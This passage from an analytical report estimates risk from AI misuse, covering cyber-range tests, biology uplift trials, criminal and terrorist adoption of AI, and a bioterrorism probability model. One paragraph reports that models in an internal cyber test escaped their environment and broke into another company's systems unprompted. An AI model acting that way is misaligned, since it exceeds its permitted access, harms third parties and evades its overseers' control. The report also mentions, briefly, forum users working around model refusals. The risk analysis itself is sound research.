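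Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably higher. The calculation doesn't apply to other networks.

How far the result applies to real attackers depends on the test conditions. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so a customer using the public versions would face obstacles that the test removed. The range ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

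Some differences between the range and real life don't clearly favour attackers or defenders. The range had no cloud services, no real staff and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations accumulate. Old systems often give intruders a way in, while an alert employee may notice something odd. AISI also thought better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

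Analysts can learn more about actors from this test than from exam questions, because the models received only an objective and worked out the rest. A group with the same model and no safeguards on it could therefore attack a similar network without a skilled hacker. It wouldn't need much money either, since Zorz puts the median cost of a run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

But the test doesn't show which groups could get such a model. OpenAI keeps these two on its own computers. A criminal would have to defeat their safeguards, steal them or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In a 2026 assessment of cyber skills, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this finding couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps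 in closed models' ability.

A second evaluator found clearer limits to what the model can break into than the AISI range had shown. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

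An accident has also provided evidence that these abilities carry over from artificial networks to real ones. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This wasn't misuse, because nobody had asked the models to do it.

Neither AISI's range nor Irregular's challenges tested human attackers with and without the model. Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A trial would have to compare experienced criminals, who might gain little skill but work much faster, with beginners, who might get nearly all of their ability from the model.

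### Trials with and without AI

The most direct evidence of uplift comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the AI. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in talent and experience, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

RAND made an early attempt in 2024 with a study that compared attack plans made with and without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a red-team study of the same design, with 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

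Later researchers gave people more demanding tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of the 47 completed one long task each. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4.

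The same generation of models made far less difference in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged most of the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

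The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. Because hardly anyone finished, the trial had little power to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

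The AI group did slightly better on other measures. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered participants modestly, had no effect or helped them substantially, but a fivefold increase in success is very unlikely.

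The task was in some ways easier than a real plot, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into a single project. It was harder in other ways, because they could work only four hours a day, couldn't ask anyone for help and had only four hours' training in using AI. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault.

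In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, which was one cause of the result. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same problems. Another possible explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

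That finding makes the trial less reassuring about today's models than about those of 2025. Better models wouldn't have helped much if poor manual skill had been the only obstacle, but they could raise the success rate if bad advice was part of the problem. Only another laboratory trial can show by how much.

Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times the chance of success. If 10% succeed without AI, the figure implies that about 34% would succeed with it, and a starting rate of 50% would rise to about 82%. The participants also only wrote protocols and did not produce a virus.

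In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a small trial of its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices wrote a plan using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The difference between the two groups' scores wasn't statistically significant. The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that claim because it had no group without AI. Low scores could show that the plans were poor, but not whether AI had improved them, and two models that helped equally would also produce no difference. The comparison is better suited to the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already offers.

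Good trials are slow. METR reports that the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, and that companies launched four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check cheaper tests run in between. It also warns that the 2025 trial covered only novices. Experts working on something new may benefit in different ways, and a trial of them would be harder to design because nobody knows beforehand what would count as success.

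### What an analyst can conclude

Analysts should report a capability finding together with the conditions of the test. The AISI result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, took over a small, well-secured network that nobody was monitoring, at a median cost of $168. An analyst can infer that a gang with an equally capable model, also without safeguards, would probably not need an expert hacker to do the same. But the result doesn't show that gangs can shut down hospitals for $168, because the test didn't cover whether a gang could get such a model or whether a hospital's security staff would stop the attack.

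The analyst can conclude from the laboratory trial that AI models from mid-2025 didn't greatly increase the share of novices who completed difficult laboratory work in eight weeks. She can't conclude that AI doesn't help novices, because few participants succeeded and those with AI had an advantage at intermediate steps. The trial gives even less support to the claim that AI doesn't help terrorists, since some terrorists have scientific training and none of them is limited to models from 2025.

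A negative finding can support a low estimate of likelihood if the testers used the best tools available to the actor and made a serious effort to elicit their capabilities. The estimate should have an expiry date. AISI's hardest range went from unsolved to solved within one generation of OpenAI's models, so anyone who kept relying on a reassuring result from the older model would have been misled.

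Even a perfect trial gives only the probability of success if somebody tries. Suppose it shows that a gang with AI has a 45% chance of disabling a particular hospital. If the chance that a gang makes one attempt this year is 2%, the chance of a successful attack is 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9%. If the chance of an attempt is 40%, the chance of a successful attack is 18%. The analyst can't learn from the trial which of these is closer to the truth. An AI company that has promised to add safeguards at a certain level of capability can act on the 45% alone, but a hospital deciding how much to spend on backups also needs to know how often gangs are likely to try.

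## Why is a capability often left unused?

In 2013 computer scientists found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image-recognition program misidentify it. By early 2025 their paper had more than 18,000 citations, and other researchers had shown that similar tricks might fool driverless cars and virus scanners. Yet *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) noted a "striking absence" of documented cases in which anyone had used the method to cause harm. People who want to get past a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

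An attacker has little reason to adopt a tool that doesn't solve a problem he has. The gang in the hospital example may already have ways into networks, and its main difficulty may be laundering the ransom. It may lack the intent, for instance because a patient's death would bring more police attention than the money is worth. Its members may stick to tools they know. They may distrust a new tool that sometimes fails, because a failed break-in can alert the hospital. They may also fear that an AI company will keep a record of their requests and pass it to the police.

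Cost can outweigh a gain in capability. Suppose a successful attack earns a criminal gang $50,000. Its old tools succeed 10% of the time and cost $1,000 per attempt, so an attempt earns an average of 0.10 × $50,000 − $1,000 = $4,000. An AI tool succeeds 12% of the time but costs $3,000 per attempt in fees and time spent learning to use it, so the average is only $3,000 and the gang keeps its old tools. If the cost of the AI tool then falls to $500, the average rises to $5,500 and the gang has a reason to switch. An analyst who tracked only test scores would miss this change because the tool is no more capable than before.

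### What a tool offers a terrorist

The psychologist James J. Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, such as the food, lookout or escape from predators that a tree may offer. In technology, an affordance is what a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its designers intended it. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap Swiss timer, sold to remind motorists about parking meters, was reliable enough to use in bombs.

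Users can also misjudge what a tool can do. A hidden affordance is a use they haven't noticed, and a false affordance is a use the tool only seems to have. For example, a chatbot that gives a terrorist confident but wrong advice has a false affordance.

In 2007 Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed nine qualities that make a technology attractive to violent groups, including that it is reliable, easy to obtain, uncomplicated and safe for the user. Audrey Kurth Cronin later named ten, including a low price, simplicity and maturity. Terrorism scholars have since sorted these 19 qualities into three categories: capability, availability and effect. Capability here means the real and perceived properties of the tool, not what a particular actor could accomplish. Availability is how easily a terrorist can get and use the tool. Effect is what its use achieves, physically and in the minds of an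 audience.

Generative AI can clearly write propaganda and research targets. But terrorists could already write leaflets and study a building online, so they gain speed and volume more than a new ability. The evidence for chatbots that radicalise people at scale, or for new kinds of weapon, still consists mainly of scenarios. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious operational capability.

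AI is available almost everywhere, since many models are free or cheap and people can use them without training. Internet access is still scarce in some places with severe terrorist threats, such as Chad, where only 13% of people were online in 2025. But national figures are a poor guide to an armed group's access, because the group needs only one member with a connection. Juelich found that former Boko Haram members had been using AI for years.

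The most doubtful part of machine-written propaganda is its effect. A group can generate thousands of posts without gaining a single recruit, because people ignore most of what they see and judge the rest by what they and their friends already believe. Machine-written material may even reduce a group's support. For example, a jihadist movement would find it hard to claim religious authority for teaching that it attributed to an algorithm.

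This reasoning supports the view that terrorists gain mostly efficiency from generative AI. It fits the record so far, but nobody has tested either list of qualities empirically, and several are open to dispute. With 19 qualities to choose from, an analyst can also explain almost any outcome afterwards, by calling a tool cheap and simple if terrorists adopt it or immature if they don't. The efficiency gain may not be small either, because a group that halves its planning time could attempt twice as many attacks if nothing else limits it.

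A lack of observed use is also weak evidence that a capability is unused if investigators could easily have missed it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain group uses AI to plan attacks, and that investigators would have a 50% chance of finding out if it did. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to 25%, which is (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6). With a 90% chance of finding out, it would fall to about 6%.

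A finding that a capability is little used goes out of date, just as a failed capability test does. Most of the evidence that terrorists make limited use of AI predates the summer of 2026, and so predates the latest jump in AISI's results. The efficiency view should hold longest where the obstacle is physical or social, such as obtaining a pathogen or winning a recruit's trust, and is least secure where the obstacle was expertise at a computer.

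### Adoption and impact in cyberattacks

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, researchers at Cisco, designed a framework for judging the risk from AI in cyberattacks. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that a benchmark identifies a hazard but gives only part of the frequency estimate, because it measures how reliably a model does a task but not whether attackers will want to use it.

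They therefore add four factors that affect adoption: whether AI cuts costs, whether it lets an attacker reach many more victims, whether unskilled people can use it, and whether it helps attackers evade defences. Three more factors affect impact: who the likely users are, whether the attack is new, and whether many more people become able to carry it out.

Their running example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. AI seems to meet all four conditions for adoption, because it writes fluent messages cheaply, in any quantity and for anyone. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected to see a large effect after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed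 to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. The numbers then stayed roughly stable into 2024.

The drop suggests that web domains limited phishing more than writing did. Suppose a campaign takes 100 hours of work, with four hours spent on writing and 96 on websites, mailing and collecting the money. An AI system that did all the writing would save only 4% of the work.

Criminals may not want fluent writing. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, because anyone who replies to one is likely to be easy to cheat. If he is right, researchers who test whether AI can write a convincing email are measuring the wrong skill.

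But the phishing figures can't rule out an effect, because they count attacks rather than losses. If better messages doubled the share of recipients who fell for them, losses could double while the number of attacks stayed the same. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say the reason for the flat trend is unclear, and that criminals may be adopting AI gradually.

One formal case study examined hackers asking chatbots for technical help. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 questions based on a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, phrased neutrally as a real user might. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the questions but answered only 33% to 55% correctly. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of openly criminal requests from an existing benchmark. Tests that use blunt requests can therefore overstate how much protection refusals provide.

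| Factor | AI-written phishing messages | A chatbot that answers hackers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Yes, but perhaps only for a small part of the work | No large saving |
| More victims at once | Yes, if writing is what limits the attacker | No dramatic change |
| Use by unskilled people | Easy to use | Faster learning, but not enough for a complete novice |
| Evading defences | Possibly, through more fluent text | No expected change |
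| Likely users | From petty criminals to states | A broad range, including state-linked groups |
| A new kind of attack | No, since people already write such messages | No, mostly faster use of known techniques |
| Many more attackers | Little change, since a campaign needs much else | Little change, since users need technical knowledge |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk from such chatbots as moderate, although it might look high from the compliance figures alone. No formula turns the seven factors into this rating, so another analyst could weigh them differently. The framework is more useful for identifying what would change the rating. Lukošiūtė and Swanda would worry more if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate, or if freely available software automated the work that ransomware gangs do after breaking in.

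Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities, though they accept that their list of factors is probably incomplete. They are answering the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will take up, so researchers might do better to test a wide range and treat the results as an early warning.

### What has changed since 2025

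The three models in that experiment are long out of date, and some of the worrying conditions have begun to appear. Google's published assessments show the change, though it has not been steady. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers shifting from using AI just for productivity to deploying malicious software that uses AI while it runs. The February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains, in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software. In the May edition, the group reported that attackers were moving towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

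The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. They used Claude models for cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons software and biological research, among other purposes.

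Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. On speed, one criminal operation went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours. On scale, a single French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets linked to European politics and got inside at least 14. Depth includes access to specialist knowledge, and attackers who didn't understand a victim's systems often left the details to the AI.

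These are investigators' judgements, not measurements like those from a randomised trial. Anthropic can't watch the same activist attempt the same attacks without AI, so it can only compare what he did with what investigators would expect of one person without AI, and that expectation may be wrong.

None of the cyberattacks depended on a wholly new technique. Anthropic argues that AI changed their economics by doing work that had once required a team, which made less valuable targets worth attacking. The invented gang's calculation changed in the same way when the cost fell from $3,000 to $500. The phishing example is also less reassuring now, because AI can save some of the other 96 hours. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to register domains and run the servers for its phishing, as well as to send the messages.

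Thefts of AI access are also good evidence that some attackers value the tools. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on access stolen from Anthropic's customers, and other criminals stole such access to sell.

Using AI didn't guarantee an effect. One commercial propaganda operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached real listeners because it had a radio station. The comparison supports the argument that terrorists need an audience more than they need text. However, Anthropic stopped the fake news network early, and it might have found readers later.

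People also did work that AI couldn't. In April 2026 a China-based company ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company still hired people for live video calls to convince customers that the other profiles were real. In Yemen, a group used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed.

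Using a capability doesn't prove intent to cause harm, either. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used its models for biological research that could also serve weapons development, and says it does not claim the scientists meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

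### What criminals tell one another

Studies of criminal forums are less alarming. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss cybercrime. They found 97,895 conversations that matched AI-related search terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one author read more than 20,000 others. They later added material up to July 2026.

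Cybercriminals' adoption of AI was patchy until the end of 2025. Beginners preferred ready-made attack programs, which they could use without understanding them. Skilled programmers used chatbots much as they had used search engines and reference sheets, to fix errors and write routine code. Hughes and colleagues argue that programming was never the main obstacle for most cybercriminals, whose businesses depend more on organisation, marketing and getting paid.

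The forums also contain an example of a false affordance. Sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots supposedly built for crime, and users discussed them eagerly, but hardly anyone reported doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, and that anyone could get similar or better results by other means.

Cost, reliability and habit all come up in the conversations. Users ran into limits on how much they could ask, worried about using untested AI-written code, and complained about programs they couldn't maintain. Some thought relying on AI would erode their skills, which matter to a hacker's reputation. New members came for company as well as knowledge, and a chatbot couldn't give them a group to belong to.

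Safeguards added to the inconvenience. After 2024, forum members found that ways around a commercial model's refusals often stopped working within a week. They could turn to open-weight models, but complained that these were slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that imperfect safeguards still deter large-scale misuse by beginners, because a business can't easily rely on a method that keeps failing.

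AI made more difference to schemes that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance fraud. Even in these schemes, it didn't always raise profits. Some romance fraudsters complained that the lonely people they used to target were now talking to chatbots instead.

Adoption spread quickly after January 2026, when forum members began using Claude widely for general programming. Beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it, and many people finished projects but couldn't make money from them. In June, the security company Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) similarly concluded that AI mostly speeds up routine criminal work and that attackers are not taking up fully autonomous hacking as expected. Sophos' *AI in the underground* adds that some criminals remain sceptical and that many boasts about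 AI on the forums are unverified.

Open forums are a limited source, because the most capable criminals may talk only in private. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed cybercrime, they would expect to see people selling tools and services based on it. This argument is reasonable for specialised criminal products but weaker for general-purpose AI, because a criminal who can subscribe to a good commercial product doesn't need an underground market. Hughes and colleagues also found that forum members who asked for automated tools were often told to use the ordinary commercial ones.

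### Why the two pictures differ

Anthropic and the forum researchers may both be right, because they are looking at different people. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The forums show what ordinary cybercriminals discuss. Suppose 20 criminals out of 1,000 use AI agents and attack 50 victims each, while the other 980 still attack one each. The 20 would account for 1,000 of the 1,980 victims, even though the typical criminal hasn't changed.

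An analyst can't work out the real proportions of misuse from company disclosures. Anthropic sees what people do with Claude, but not what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Some of the actors it caught also used other companies' models. Once a propaganda operation publishes its material, Anthropic has to rely on outside research to learn what happened next. The users it fails to detect are likely to include some of the most careful.

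A model's absence from the published cases is therefore hard to interpret. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic reported no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their stricter safeguards may have kept attackers away, and one researcher working on bird flu was limited to weaker models. But the published cases would look the same if some attackers had used the stronger models without being caught.

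Changes in the number of banned accounts can also be misleading. If 1,000 people misuse a model each year and the company detects 10% of them, it bans 100. If it detects 30% the next year, it bans 300, even though misuse hasn't grown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tried to build an index of AI incidents, lists this among the biases in its data and notes that companies may also change what they count. In incident databases that rely on the press, growing interest in AI brings more reports at first, but journalists may stop covering incidents once they become routine.

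Prevention also keeps cases out of the record. In May 2026 Google described an attacker who had planned to use a software exploit on a wide scale, and said that its early discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack. The plan is evidence of intent and some capability, but it does not add to a count of victims.

Analysts can miss the most important change because of the categories they use. In a separate study, Anthropic matched all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI system that runs a whole attack without human help. A count of techniques could therefore be the same for a person who took a month to break in and an AI agent that took an afternoon.

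Researchers can introduce selection effects of their own. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to choose some of the conversations they read, and it favoured long discussions of AI-assisted programming. On its own, that sample would have given a misleading impression of what forum members were doing. The random samples showed that other uses of AI were much more common.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for fake sexual images of real people, as a sign of how well safeguards are working. This measure doesn't depend on any company's ability to catch offenders. A rising price could mean that the images have become harder to make or that more people want them, so an analyst would also need to track the number of sellers.

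## How is the probability of a specific attack estimated?

To estimate the probability of an attack that nobody has ever carried out, such as one person deliberately starting an epidemic, an analyst has to divide the attack into parts, look for evidence about each part and fill the gaps with judgement. Forum posts and closed accounts can show whether familiar kinds of misuse are growing, but they can't give this probability.

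Righetti (2025) estimated the probability of a bioterrorist attack in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. He considered attacks in which an individual, or a group of up to five, deliberately releases an infectious virus without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counted an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years. These definitions leave out state weapons programmes, larger groups and diseases such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person, so his figures cover only part of the biological risk from AI.

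### Six inputs

Righetti multiplies six estimates to get the expected number of deaths per year. He makes the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
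| Laboratory success: the share who could make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success: the share of those who would also manage the rest of the plot | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent: how many per million of those capable people would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Spread: the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

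Laboratory success assumes a working laboratory and no interference from the police. Operational success covers real-world difficulties, such as obtaining materials and staying undetected. The summary tables in Righetti's report label operational success as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but the reasoning behind it shows that it is the share who succeed. The report also gives two different figures for science graduates, 50% in the text and 26% in the table.

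The probability of each step has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a group of 100 would-be attackers might include ten careful people and 90 careless ones. Only five, all of them careful, could make the virus, so the laboratory success rate is 5%. The chance of avoiding arrest is 80% for the careful and 10% for the careless, which averages 17% across the group. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.85%, which is too low because everyone who succeeds in the laboratory is careful. The correct probability is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%.

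A long chain of estimates comes out too low when forecasters judge each stage without assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. They call this error the multiple-stage fallacy, and Righetti warned his reviewers about it. He also gave science graduates a higher chance of operational success than he would have given the average novice, because anyone who had mastered the laboratory work would probably be unusually able.

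### Counting, comparing and asking

The evidence for the six inputs varies greatly in quality. The number of people is the easiest to estimate, because governments publish figures on degrees and wealth. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to cover earlier years (allowing for fewer graduates and outdated skills), by 0.6 for the share who could afford a laboratory, and by 3.5 to extend the figure worldwide. The result is about 87,000 people. He rounds this to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

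Laboratory success depends partly on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey of experts that the number still at work roughly halves each time the required effort doubles. Of the people willing to spend a month on an attack, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. He checked this pattern against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The survey answers imply that 63% of the science graduates who succeeded would have worked for at least a year. An AI model would therefore add much more risk if it enabled people who would give up after a few months to succeed before then.

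For operational success, Righetti relies on reference classes. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their frequency to inform an estimate. The choice of class can change the answer greatly:

| Reference class | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plots since the Second World War to assassinate a US president, counting any injury as success | 2 of 32 | 6% |
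| Attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23 | 78% |

None of these is a close match. Presidents have exceptional protection, and people who write about heists tend to choose successful ones. Righetti therefore treats the first rate as a lower bound and the last as an upper bound, which still leaves a wide range for judgement.

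Intent is even harder to estimate. Righetti counts about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, or 0.01 per million people a year. Assassination attempts on US presidents suggest a rate of 0.1 per million. Some survey respondents gave answers as high as 100 per million, but Righetti suspects they misread the question. Public records may also miss many attempts. They show about eight US cases involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some of the experts he interviewed believe the true figure is more than ten a year.

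To estimate the chance of spread, Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it takes hold. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He bases these figures largely on private conversations and withholds the details because they could help an attacker. That is a good reason for secrecy, but most readers can't check a number that directly scales the result. Deaths are easier to estimate because historians and epidemiologists have studied natural epidemics for centuries. Righetti estimates between 100,000 and 10 million.

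### From a trial result to a probability

Righetti wanted to know how the probability would change if AI became more helpful. He defined "more helpful" by the results of two hypothetical trials, so that a developer could check whether a real model meets the definition.

In the laboratory trial, 100 science graduates try to produce a virus about as complex as influenza. Each group has three months, $100,000 and a financial reward for success. One group has the internet and AI models from 2023, and the other has the internet and the best current models with their refusals removed. A model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%, and another team can repeat the result. In the planning trial, graduates spend two weeks designing an attack, and judges from the US national security community mark the plans. The threshold is an average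 of seven out of nine, which is "satisfactory" on the marking scheme. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND study.

Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial was shorter and its participants had less training, but their gain from AI was nowhere near ten points.

Righetti estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold if a model crossed both thresholds and nobody took further precautions. The table shows 90% credible intervals in brackets, meaning the estimator thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within the interval.

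| | Before | After AI crosses both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' annual probability | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
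| Reviewers' expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the probability grows less because most of the newcomers are science graduates and others, who are less likely than biologists to try. In another scenario, AI also helps discover new viruses. The annual probability rises only slightly more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach about 50,000 because the epidemics are deadlier.

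Much of the uncertainty is common to both columns, so the overlap between the before and after intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If viruses spread less easily than Righetti thinks, for instance, both probabilities are too high, but the second is still much larger than the first.

About a third of the rise comes from science graduates' greater success in the laboratory, which is the only change the trial would measure. Multiplying the inputs in the first table gives an annual probability of 0.15%. Increasing only science graduates' laboratory success, from 1% to 11%, raises the probability to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double biologists' success to 40%, which brings the probability to 0.58%, and raise everyone else's to 1%, which brings it to 0.68%. Finally, he assumes that science graduates and others would be twice as likely to try once they knew that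 AI could help, which brings it to 1.1%.

The planning trial has no separate effect on the total. Righetti thinks AI would help attackers plan, but that people who got through the laboratory stage with its help would be less able than those who manage it alone. He assumes these two effects roughly cancel out.

### Why the figures don't multiply out

Righetti's figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median, or middle, of 100,000 results. To produce each result, a computer draws a random value for each of the six inputs from that input's range and multiplies the six values. This is why his figure differs from the 3,750 a reader would get by multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths.

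The 2.5 million, however, is an average, and a few very bad cases can pull an average far above the median. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, one million or ten million people. The median is one million, but the average is 3.7 million. Righetti's range for deaths has a similar shape, with a median of about one million. Multiplying 0.15% by one million gives 1,500, which is much closer to his 2,000. Rounding explains some of the smaller mismatches.

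The estimate also depends on whether it uses the median or the average. If the simulated results follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values, an interval of 146 to 35,000 implies an average of about 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times the median. A government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it might save would normally want the average, because the median gives almost no weight to the worst cases.

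### Which assumption matters most

An analyst can find the most important assumption by changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their published values. In this table, four of the inputs each go from the bottom to the top of Righetti's ranges, before any new help from AI is included.

| Input | Range | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Intent among biology PhDs | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.2% |
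| Intent among science graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 0.13% to 0.43% |
| Chance that a release spreads | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.31% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.25% |

Uncertainty about how many biologists want to cause an epidemic changes the estimate 25-fold, more than the sevenfold effect of AI. Trials can reduce uncertainty about laboratory success, but that uncertainty changes the estimate only twofold.

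After AI crosses the thresholds, the estimate depends most on the intent of science graduates, because their share of attempts rises from 20% to about 60%. If their intent ranged from a tenth of what Righetti assumes to ten times as much, the annual probability would range from 0.5% to 7%.

Raising both ability and intent also increases the risk far more than raising either alone. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. An assessment that treats intent as fixed while AI makes attacks easier could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

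### The reviewers

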